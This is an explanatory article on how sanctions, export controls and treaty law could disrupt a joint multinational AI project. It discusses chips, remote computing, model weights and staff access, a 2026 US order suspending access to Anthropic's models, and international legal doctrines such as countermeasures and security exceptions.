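# Sanctions, export controls and treaty obligations in a joint AI project

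## How a member's law can forbid what the charter promises

In a joint AI project, several states pool money, computing hardware and people to develop AI models, and share the results. The treaty or founding agreement that binds them, called the charter, sets out what the members owe one another. Members are usually states, but a body such as Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, can also be one. Each member keeps its own laws on dealings with foreigners and continues to change them after signing the charter. A member's sanctions or export-control law can therefore make it an offence to deliver what the charter requires from that member.

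No joint project yet works on frontier models, those at or near the most capable in existence, so nobody has seen this conflict inside one. The nearest experience comes from AI companies under export controls and from joint projects in other sciences, above all ITER, the fusion reactor in France, where Russia has remained a full member despite European sanctions.

### Proposals for a joint project

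Several proposals are named after an older institution. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argued for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites. Brundage left open who the members would be, how they would make decisions and who could sell the results, and conceded that the idea was far from ready for policymakers because nobody had written a detailed plan that reconciled it with the interests of companies and states.

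In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Members would be rewarded with access to advanced chips, and a companion agreement would deny such chips to states without certified AI regulation. The design depends on export controls, which could later be used to cut off a member's access to chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out a European plan costed at 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years. Membership would at first be open to EU and neighbouring states and to trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, with tiers added later to protect sensitive technology.

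*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) leaves out both the United States and China. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and hardware but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone, and projects that a leading computing cluster will cost about 20.6 billion dollars by 2028. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most concrete text and includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The draft treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. It has nine founding members and gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes.

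Governments took a first step of their own on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as non-profit and puts the private commitments at 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than a billion euros and the expected start as the second quarter of 2027. EFAI still consists of plans and pledges, and its funding is a small fraction of what the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary.

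In *The Moonshot*, Leicht complains that nobody with frontier ambitions is working out how to protect such a project from American coercion and a backlash at home at the same time. This is slightly unfair to Abecassis and colleagues, who warn that a foreign supplier could cut off rented computing power. But the complaint is reasonable on the legal side. Forethought's draft treaty entitles members to buy frontier chips and has no provision for cases where a member's export-control law forbids the sale.

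### What the members would exchange

Chips matter most, because developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised processors at once, and few countries have that many. Abecassis and colleagues note that, for the bridge powers, computing power in practice means chips produced by American companies. They also propose concentrating the work in a few core facilities, fewer than there are members. Most members would then have little of the hardware at home. They would instead get computing time, meaning the use of chips on another member's territory (the host) for a set period.

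Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A host can end a partner's computing time by closing its account, but no one can take back weights that the partner has already copied. Forethought would therefore encrypt the weights and give each founding member only a part, so that no one could reassemble them unless two thirds of the founding members agreed. A simpler charter would give every member a full copy.

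Members contribute every year, in cash or in kind, and may get back a share of any profit. These payments are plainly transfers, but the law often treats technical help and staff posts as transfers too. An engineer who explains to a colleague how to run a training cluster passes on technology. If the colleague is a foreign national, some countries treat the explanation as an export, known as a deemed export, even when both people are in the same office. This matters a good deal to a project that would deliberately recruit across borders. Of the hundred most-cited researchers in machine learning, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 who come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to bring many of them home.

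### Treaties, sanctions and export controls

A treaty obligation is a promise that a state makes to other states and that is binding under international law. Sanctions are legal measures that a state or group of states uses to restrict dealings with a foreign state, organisation or person. A common form is the asset freeze, which blocks a listed person's property and bars others from providing that person with funds or resources. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. Sanctions depend mainly on who the other party is, whereas export controls depend mainly on what is being sent, although the licensing office also considers where it is going and who will use it.

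| | Treaty obligation | Sanctions | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To let states rely on one another's future conduct | To press a target to change its conduct, or to weaken it | To keep sensitive goods and knowledge from rivals and misusers |
| Who imposes it | Nobody; each state consents | A government, a group such as the EU, or the UN Security Council | A national government, in the EU under common rules |
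| How it changes | By amendment or withdrawal, usually over months or years | By executive decision, sometimes overnight | By new regulations, or by a letter to a single company with immediate effect |

Conflicts arise because a member's law can change much faster than the charter. Members need years to negotiate and ratify a charter and one another's agreement to amend it, while any one of them can change its sanctions list or export rules within a day. A supplier or engineer who ignores an export control may also face a fine or prison, whereas nobody goes to prison because a state has broken a charter. Whichever obligation takes priority under international law, the people who ship the chips and send the files will tend to obey the law of the country they work in.

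### Two kinds of collision

A member's law can conflict with the charter when that member sanctions another member. How much of the project's work stops depends on the measure. An asset freeze on a single research institute might block only the payments and posts that run through that institute, while a ban on dealings with the whole state would stop nearly everything. If the sanctioning member's banks may not accept money from the sanctioned member, the project can also lose that member's contribution at the same time as the member loses its benefits.

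The other conflict can arise without any dispute between members. A member's export-control law may forbid a transfer to any foreign partner, or require a licence that the government then withholds, even if that partner is a close ally. Something very similar happened in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 article by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that less than two weeks later the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version.

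The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. On 30 June, two and a half weeks after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. By the next day, the company had restored Fable worldwide, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

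In that episode, the fifteen countries had access because a company had offered it, and they had no treaty to invoke. Suppose a charter had promised them the same access, with no clause for such a case. The United States would have broken that promise to all its partners at once, and foreign staff could not have opened a model that they had helped to build. A project whose training runs last months could perhaps bear a stop of two and a half weeks, but on the first day the partners would have had no way of knowing that it would be so short.

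Sanctions on one member deprive that member of its share, but the rest can in principle carry on. An export control on all transfers keeps the technology from every partner except the state that imposed it, though friendly partners can apply for a licence with some hope of getting one. Governments also combine the two measures, as the United States and the EU did against Russia in 2022, which stops both payments and hardware.

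Whether sanctions or export controls pose the greater risk to a project depends on its members. EFAI's seven founding states adopt their main sanctions jointly, through the EU, so one of them is very unlikely to sanction another. An export control is a much more likely problem, and it may well come from the United States, which is not a founder.

### Carve-out clauses and exemptions

Members can settle a conflict between a charter promise and national law in advance. They can write a carve-out clause into the charter, which excuses a member from a promise when its national law forbids performance. The state that makes the restricting law can also write an exemption for the project into that law, so that the member can keep its promise.

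A carve-out clause protects the member that fails to deliver. If that member withholds computing time under the clause, it has broken no obligation, but its partner still goes without. The clause also does not help a chip supplier or a bank in the restricting state, which must obey national law whatever the governments have agreed. If the clause excuses whatever national law forbids, a member can escape any promise it comes to regret by changing its own export-control law.

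An exemption allows suppliers to ship and banks to pay, so the exchange can continue. But unless the state that granted it has promised otherwise, that state can repeal it or let it expire without asking anyone. An exemption from this year's sanctions does not automatically apply to next year's, and it has no effect on the laws of other states. Even while an exemption is in force, a bank may refuse a lawful payment for fear of breaking sanctions, which is known as overcompliance.

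A project therefore needs both an exemption and a carve-out clause. When an exemption lapses, the clause determines whether the member is in breach, and it can set conditions for excusing the member, such as early notice or the return of money already paid. While an exemption is in force, members have little reason to use the clause, and this matters most when the clause is too generous. If a project has neither, the member must break either its own law or the charter, and the dispute is then about which prevails.

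The law of a non-member is harder to provide for. If American export controls stopped chip deliveries to a European host, a broad enough carve-out could excuse the host towards its partners, but only the United States could grant an exemption from the controls, and it would not be a party to the charter. Some of these governments do meet the United States in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that the EU joined in June 2026. Brookings describes it as the default for middle powers that have not built a complementary framework of their own, which suggests that they would be in a weak position to ask for an exemption.

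### A project with four members

In an invented example, four states, A, B, C and D, set up a joint AI project and pay 4, 3, 2 and 1 billion dollars a year. The total of 10 billion is close to what the Centre for Future Generations estimated for its European plan. B hosts the project and has 100,000 AI chips on its territory. This number is realistic, since the EU's call for tenders for large AI computing centres requires at least 100,000 high-performance processors, as Agence Europe reports. A's export-control law applies to the chips in B, much as American law can apply to American chips abroad.

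The charter promises each member computing time in proportion to its payment (40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent) and a copy of the weights of every model the project trains. A pays the most and has legal power over the project's machines. B houses them but cannot change the law that governs them. D pays the least and has no dispute with anyone.

In year three A sanctions C.

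## Finding where sanctions and export controls would reach the project

Before signing the charter, the four members could have worked out much of what A's sanctions would stop. They could have listed every flow promised in the charter and checked each one against the laws of every member and of any outside state whose technology the project uses.

A joint AI project has roughly seven flows: chips, spare parts, remote computing, model weights, know-how, cash and staff access. Spare parts are listed separately because a cluster of 100,000 chips constantly needs replacements, and the licence for the original shipment may not cover them. Checking each flow against the sanctions and export controls of each of the four members takes 56 tests, or 70 if the chips come from a fifth state. Most tests take minutes because most national laws don't cover most of the flows.

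For each flow, the drafters need to establish what moves, whether a control list names it, which country's tools and software went into it, which borders it crosses, who receives it and what the recipient will do with it. Whether restrictions apply can also depend on the recipient's parent company or, for staff, on nationality. When D's researchers log in from home to the machines in B, no hardware moves, and B's own law may not apply. But A could require a licence before B gives an outsider time on the chips, and D could then lose its access even if it has no dispute with anyone.

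### How American law reaches abroad

American law matters to nearly every such project, even one without the United States as a member, because the leading chips are American designs. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, continue to apply to an item when it moves. If a French host passes American chips on to a partner in Brazil, that is a re-export and can need a licence, just as a shipment from the United States would. A change of user or purpose inside France is an in-country transfer, which can also need one. Foreign products that merely contain some controlled American parts are usually outside the regulations if those parts make up no more than a quarter of the value (a tenth for a few embargoed destinations), but this exception does not cover some advanced computing items.

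The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it applies to items made outside the United States that never entered the country. BIS considers whether the item is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. It also considers what the item is, and where it is going or who will receive it. If the item meets all the conditions in any one version of the rule, American law applies as if the item had been exported from the United States. BIS has added versions over the years, for instance in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, published in December 2024. The version for advanced computing chips applies whatever the destination, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept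 this worldwide scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026. The leading AI chips are made in Taiwanese factories full of American equipment, so such a chip is under American jurisdiction throughout a journey from Taiwan to Finland.

Buying Chinese chips does not avoid American export controls. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaching them, with penalties that could include imprisonment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

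Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American law treats a deemed export as an export to the foreigner's home country. If an engineer in California shows the same controlled design to a French colleague and an Iranian one, the first disclosure is an export to France and the second an export to Iran, and the company may need a licence for only one of them. A similar rule applies when staff in one foreign country release American technology to a national of another. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreigners for this purpose. A project therefore needs to know the nationality and residence status of everyone who will see controlled technology, in any country.

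An item can be under American jurisdiction without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on lists that have changed several times in two years.

### Chips, remote computing and weights in December 2026

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few restrictions, a large middle group with stricter licensing and limits on quantity, and countries of concern with near-total denial. It also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud providers to treat requests from some foreign customers for help training such a model as a warning sign.

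According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remained law for another eighteen months, though Rozenshtein and others have written as if the announcement or something earlier had ended it. BIS formally removed most of it, including the weights category, on 19 November 2026. A drafter who relied on the announcement could also have missed an older requirement from November 2023, which BIS reminded exporters on 31 May 2026 had remained in force all along, as Greenberg Traurig (2026) reported. Under that requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the organisation itself is elsewhere, as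 a Chinese member's institute in Geneva would be.

The November 2026 rule restores older licence requirements for chips sent to three groups of countries identified in the regulations. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of smuggling risks. Sales to US-headquartered buyers in these five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the deal. No destination-based licence requirement applies to chips shipped to Paris or Warsaw for a European user.

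Even China can get some chips under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which introduced case-by-case review for certain semiconductors bound for China and Macau. One condition in the Federal Register is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If a charter promised chips to a site in China, keeping that promise would therefore depend on the supplier's American sales.

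BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a data centre could therefore lawfully sell computing time to customers who could not lawfully have been sent the chips. The interim final rule narrows that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

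This rule restricts access indirectly, since access itself still does not count as an export. Anyone who ships, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its operations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If A's law were American law and C were one of the embargoed countries, C's fifth of the machines in B, 20,000 chips, would be about 26 times the threshold.

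Morrison Foerster describes features of the rules that would particularly affect a joint project. BIS counts data centres that share work as one unit, so spreading the machines over several sites does not avoid the controls. A change of use counts as a transfer, even if the chips have been in the host's building for years and the host had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve affected customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. It is less clear what happens when the customer is a ministry, because Morrison Foerster refers to companies and the Wiley alert refers to entities. States drafting a charter would need to know which is right.

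No standing American control now lists model weights. This matters for a project outside the United States because the 2025 rule had also extended the foreign direct product rule to some weights trained abroad on controlled chips. But being unlisted offers less protection than it seems to, as Anthropic discovered in June.

### The order of 12 June 2026

BIS can inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule usually involves. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had fairly regularly sent these "is informed" letters to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, naming specific customers in China. Anthropic received its letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at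 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June.

The Commerce Department required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Mythos and Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also counted access by any foreign person in the world as such a transfer. No company can apply for licences for millions of users in an evening, and Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut down both models worldwide within hours but kept its other models available.

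The letter rested on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the use of the regulation odd, because the order applied to all foreigners and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in three published opinions that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to give BIS power over such use, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. The legal case against the letter looks fairly strong, but it didn't help people who needed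 the models that weekend.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The government believed that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, describing the result as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. According to S&P Global, the head of BIS later defended the decision as the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

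Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick removed the requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The wording quoted by Tech Policy Press expressly includes deemed exports. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure, so the partner governments abroad still had to wait. The letter also left Fable under control. On 30 June Commerce ended the order altogether, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that it did so after reviewing the national security concerns.

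Users can therefore lose access to a model in an evening, and even favoured users may wait two weeks to get it back. Rozenshtein points out that even a control on weights alone, which ordinary users would hardly notice, could lock out the researchers needed to fix the fault. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider internal checks on users' nationality. For a joint project, that would mean an access system that can shut out one group while the rest keep working. Sorting colleagues by nationality is unpleasant, and some hosts' employment law may restrict it, but without it an order against some users can stop everyone's work.

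The rules for the next such case are hard to know in advance. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

### European and Chinese controls

The EU controls dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, under Regulation 2021/821. The EU sets a common list, and national authorities grant or refuse licences. Most listed items can move between EU states without a licence, which gives an all-EU project such as EFAI an advantage over a wider one. Sending listed technology out of the EU electronically counts as an export, as does making it available online to someone outside. After the EU's late 2025 update, the list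 had no entry for model weights. An authority can still require a licence for unlisted items that it believes will be used for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. A state may also add its own controls on public security grounds.

EU export controls apply to items abroad much less than American controls do. The EU has no counterpart to the foreign direct product rule and no general rule on deemed exports, though technical help to a visitor from outside the EU can need a licence where there is a military or weapons risk. EU sanctions reach further. They bind EU citizens and companies wherever they are, and anyone else for business done within the EU, so an asset freeze could stop a European engineer from helping a listed institute even outside the EU.

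China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers shipments out of the country and the supply of controlled items by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones. The second rule can work much like a deemed export rule, so a Chinese scientist on the project's staff might need permission to share controlled technology with a foreign colleague. The law also provides for controls on re-export and for holding foreigners liable if they break it. China separately restricts the export of some AI technologies, including certain algorithms for personalised recommendations. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the commerce ministry is adding 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list of those requiring registration before export.

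In October 2025 China claimed the power to control trade between other countries, much as the United States does. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to pass on certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Rare earths go into the magnets of fans, pumps and disk drives, so a host in Europe could have needed Beijing's permission for spare parts from Japan. China suspended the measure for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met that month. In return the United States suspended its "affiliates rule" for a year (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). That rule extends controls on listed companies to any company that they majority-own. Because both suspensions were temporary, anyone who tested a flow in early 2026 would have had to test it again by November. China also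 has laws that penalise firms for obeying foreign sanctions, so a supplier can be in a position where anything it does breaks one country's law.

### Choosing members and a site

Members can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing one another carefully. In the clearest example, Belfield's proposed allied project, the United States and its allies would concentrate frontier training at a few well-guarded facilities, starting with a pilot and later absorbing the remaining projects. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than leaving it to large technology companies or a single state. It would also remove the most legally difficult flows. Without China or Russia as a member, the headquarters rule and the new limits on remote computing would rarely apply, and sanctions between members would be unlikely.

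Money would also move more easily if the partners knew which rules applied. The US Treasury proposed rules on 22 October 2026 to expand its restrictions on American investment abroad, and *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) indicates that AI is among the fields where the Treasury would prohibit more investments. Such rules have mainly concerned China, and an American company that invested in a project with a Chinese partner would have to check them.

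Allies are also subject to controls. Calcara and Meyers (2026) note in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that the 2025 tiers put Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states below other EU countries, despite their support for American security policy. Had the tiers survived, Poland, now one of EFAI's founders, would have faced stricter chip licensing than France or Germany, even though all three belong to a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. Calcara and Meyers also note that President Trump said in late 2025 that only American firms would get Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. They see American policy as driven by three motives, which are denying technology to rivals, helping American industry and gaining leverage in trade talks. Only the first gives no reason to restrict allies, yet controls imposed for that reason still affected them in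 June 2026.

Membership in Pax Silica may give a government a contact to call, but there is no sign that it includes a right to an exemption. The United States launched the initiative in December 2025 to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. Calcara and Meyers found in April 2026 that Sweden and Greece had signed up, while the Netherlands hesitated to join a group that bypassed the EU. The EU itself joined in the same month as the order against Anthropic.

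The tiers that the Centre for Future Generations proposes limit what each member can expect. An inner tier might receive weights and chips, and an outer one computing time and published results. The project would then make fewer promises to the outer tier that export controls could stop it from keeping. Deciding which members belong in each tier is difficult. If the tiers copy another government's list of trusted countries, they will be out of date whenever that government changes the list, and a foreign state's preferences will shape the project's membership. Tiers based on how well a member can protect what it receives, such as by preventing theft of the weights, would last longer but match the control lists less closely.

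The project's site also affects which controls apply. A site in the United States puts every foreign employee under the deemed-export rules and makes it easy for BIS to restrict the whole project with one letter. From a site in an EU state, most transfers to other EU members need no licence, but American law still applies to the chips. Singapore or Brazil would have looked attractive until 19 November 2026, when chips for a project based there began to need an American licence. No site avoids American controls entirely while the hardware is American, and the best choice is probably a country with predictable laws and good relations with Washington.

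All this assumes that leaving out rivals is acceptable. If the members mainly want frontier models of their own, they lose little by keeping membership narrow. If they want to prevent a race between the United States and China, leaving China out protects the supply of chips but defeats the purpose. Belfield places agreements with adversaries in the last phase of the plan. By then, the allies would have built their project around excluding them. A charter that includes a rival would do better to promise it things that export controls cannot easily restrict. Openly published research generally falls outside both American and European export controls, so joint safety work could continue even if a break between members ended every shipment.

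The table gives the starting point for such a project's list in early December 2026, assuming American chips and no exemptions.

| Flow | American law | EU law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Applies worldwide; licence for China, other listed countries and their companies abroad | Licence to send listed chips out of the EU | Licence for listed items; registration for some AI products |
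| Spare parts | As for chips, with a fresh check for each replacement | Licence if the part is on the list | Rare-earth rules may apply to parts made elsewhere |
| Remote computing | Licence for the chips if Chinese or similar customers use more than about 760 H100s | Usually free, unless users also receive listed technology | Depends on whether users receive controlled technology |
| Model weights | No list entry since 19 November 2026; a letter can require a licence at once | No entry in the late-2025 list; national controls possible | Check against the restricted AI technologies |
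| Know-how | Release to a foreigner can count as an export | Electronic transfers and some technical help need a licence | Supply by a Chinese citizen to a foreigner can need a licence |
| Cash | Sanctions on listed persons; limits on some AI investment | Asset freezes bind EU citizens and companies everywhere | Sanctions can bar dealings with named foreigners |
| Staff access | Depends on nationality; permanent residents do not count as foreign | Few limits by nationality unless sanctions apply | Chinese staff may need permission to share technology |

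## Which obligation prevails in international and national law

Once A sanctions C, A's own law forbids some of what A promised in the charter. Companies and officials in A will obey that law, but A may have broken an obligation to C and owe compensation. Under international law, this depends on whether the UN ordered the sanctions and, if it did not, on whether A has one of a few recognised excuses. A's own courts may reach a different result.

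### Treaties, national law and the UN Charter

Most of the general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts much of the convention as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because they generally follow them and regard them as law. If a body such as Euratom joins a charter, the convention's rules still apply among the charter's member states under Article 3.

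Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform. A therefore cannot answer C's complaint by citing its sanctions act, even if the act was properly passed. The convention makes one exception, in Article 46, for a state that joined a treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. That exception concerns how a state gave its consent, so it does not help a state that validly joined and later changed its export rules.

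A is responsible if its parliament, courts or licensing office blocks a delivery. It is generally not responsible for a private bank that refuses a lawful payment out of caution. If such overcompliance holds up C's money, C may have no claim against A unless the charter obliges A to ensure that payments arrive.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the UN Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so binding Council sanctions also prevail. If the Council imposed an embargo on C that covered computing hardware, A, B and D would all have to stop deliveries, and none of them would owe C anything for stopping. The project's charter would remain in force, and their promises to deliver would apply again once the Council lifted the embargo.

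The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied this ranking in 1992. Libya wanted to try two men suspected of the Lockerbie airliner bombing in its own courts, and relied on an aviation treaty that allowed it to, but the Security Council had ordered Libya to hand them over. The court refused Libya interim protection because, on a preliminary view, the duty to obey the Council prevailed over the treaty.

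Sanctions that the United States or the EU adopts on its own have no such rank. Often there will be no Security Council sanctions to rely on, because each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. Members may also disagree about whether UN sanctions are in force. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions on Iran. The sanctions were due to return a month later, but China and Russia denied that they had taken effect again.

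### Suspension, countermeasures and changed circumstances

A needs a justification only for withholding what the charter promises, including computing time and weights. It may freely withdraw extras, such as informal advice or an invitation to a conference. International lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

An obvious justification for suspending treaty obligations to C is that C breached the treaty first. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, meaning repudiation of the treaty or violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty with several parties, the others can expel the offender or end the treaty if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. Under Article 65, a party that wants to suspend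 should normally notify the others and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.

Article 60 is hard to apply when C's wrong lies outside the project. Suppose that C invades a neighbour that is not a member. The invasion violates the UN Charter, but C may still be paying its 2 billion dollars a year, sending its engineers and following every rule on model security. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ held that only a material breach of the treaty itself entitles the other party to end it under the law of treaties. A violation of some other rule may justify countermeasures, but not termination. Russia's position in ITER is similar, since its invasion of Ukraine broke no obvious provision of the ITER agreement.

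A would have a better argument if the invasion involved the project. If the charter limits the models to civilian use and C's army uses one to choose targets, C has violated a provision that is probably essential to the project's purpose. A could then suspend the charter towards C, but it would need evidence, and outsiders can observe little of how a copy of the weights is used on a military network. C might also default on its payments, but A could hardly rely on the default if A's own asset freeze had blocked the money, since international courts have long refused to let a party benefit from a failure it caused.

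A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits a state to take in response to another state's breach, which need not be a breach of the charter. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility. The measure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, must be proportionate to the injury and should be reversible as far as possible. The state must first call on the other to comply, and must announce the measure and offer to negotiate, although it may act at once where its rights would otherwise be lost. It must end the measure when the other state complies.

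These conditions would affect a project's flows differently. A can pause C's computing time and credit the lost hours later, even if the field moves so fast that those hours are worth less by then. Destroying C's only copy of a model's weights would be very hard to defend as reversible. A countermeasure also excuses a breach only towards the state that did wrong. If A stops supplying spare parts for the whole cluster to hurt C, it still breaks its promises to B and D.

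The larger difficulty is that C injured its neighbour, not A. The Commission accepted that any state may demand an end to the most serious breaches, such as aggression, because all states have an interest in the rules against them. It left open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. Dozens of governments froze Russian state assets in 2022, and many lawyers now cite this as evidence that uninjured states may do so. China and Russia reject unilateral sanctions in general. It would not be safe for a charter to depend on the answer.

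A could also argue that circumstances have changed since it signed. Article 62 allows this argument only if the change was unforeseen, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The ICJ rejected the argument in the Danube case, although both countries had changed their political and economic systems since signing. States that draft an AI charter after June 2026 could hardly call sanctions or a new export control unforeseen.

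European judges have been more willing to uphold the suspension of treaty obligations. In 1991, as war spread in Yugoslavia, the European Community suspended the trade concessions it had promised that country by treaty. A German wine importer named Racke challenged the higher duties that followed. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the suspension as a response to a fundamental change of circumstances, but it checked only whether the Council had made a manifest error. *Racke* is useful to a European member defending itself in European courts, but an international tribunal would probably review a suspension more strictly.

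### Who judges a security exception

Many trade treaties contain a security exception, which lets a party depart from its obligations to protect its essential security interests. If the project's charter contains one, a member imposing sanctions would rely on it first, because it does not require a prior wrong by the other side. If the charter has no such exception, the member cannot invoke one from another treaty.

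The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances. These include war "or other emergency in international relations", and trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property have nearly identical clauses, so similar wording could govern a chip shipment, a sale of computing time and a licence to use a model. Article XXI matters even if a project's charter has no security exception, because GATT generally prohibits export bans between WTO members.

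Governments have long disagreed about how much of the clause the words "which it considers" cover. If they cover everything, a member that invokes the exception always wins. The first panel to rule on this heard Ukraine's complaint about restrictions Russia imposed from 2014 to 2016 on road and rail transit to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the panel's report. Russia did not defend the restrictions under the ordinary trade rules. It argued that the panel could only record that Russia had invoked Article XXI. The United States, a third party to the dispute, agreed that the panel could make no findings, arguing that no legal criteria existed for judging a state's view of its own security.

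The panel conceded that the grammar allowed a member alone to decide whether the listed circumstances existed. It rejected this reading in April 2019 because the circumstances would then not limit the member's discretion. The panel also looked at the 1947 negotiations, when the American delegate had warned that too wide an exception would "permit anything under the sun".

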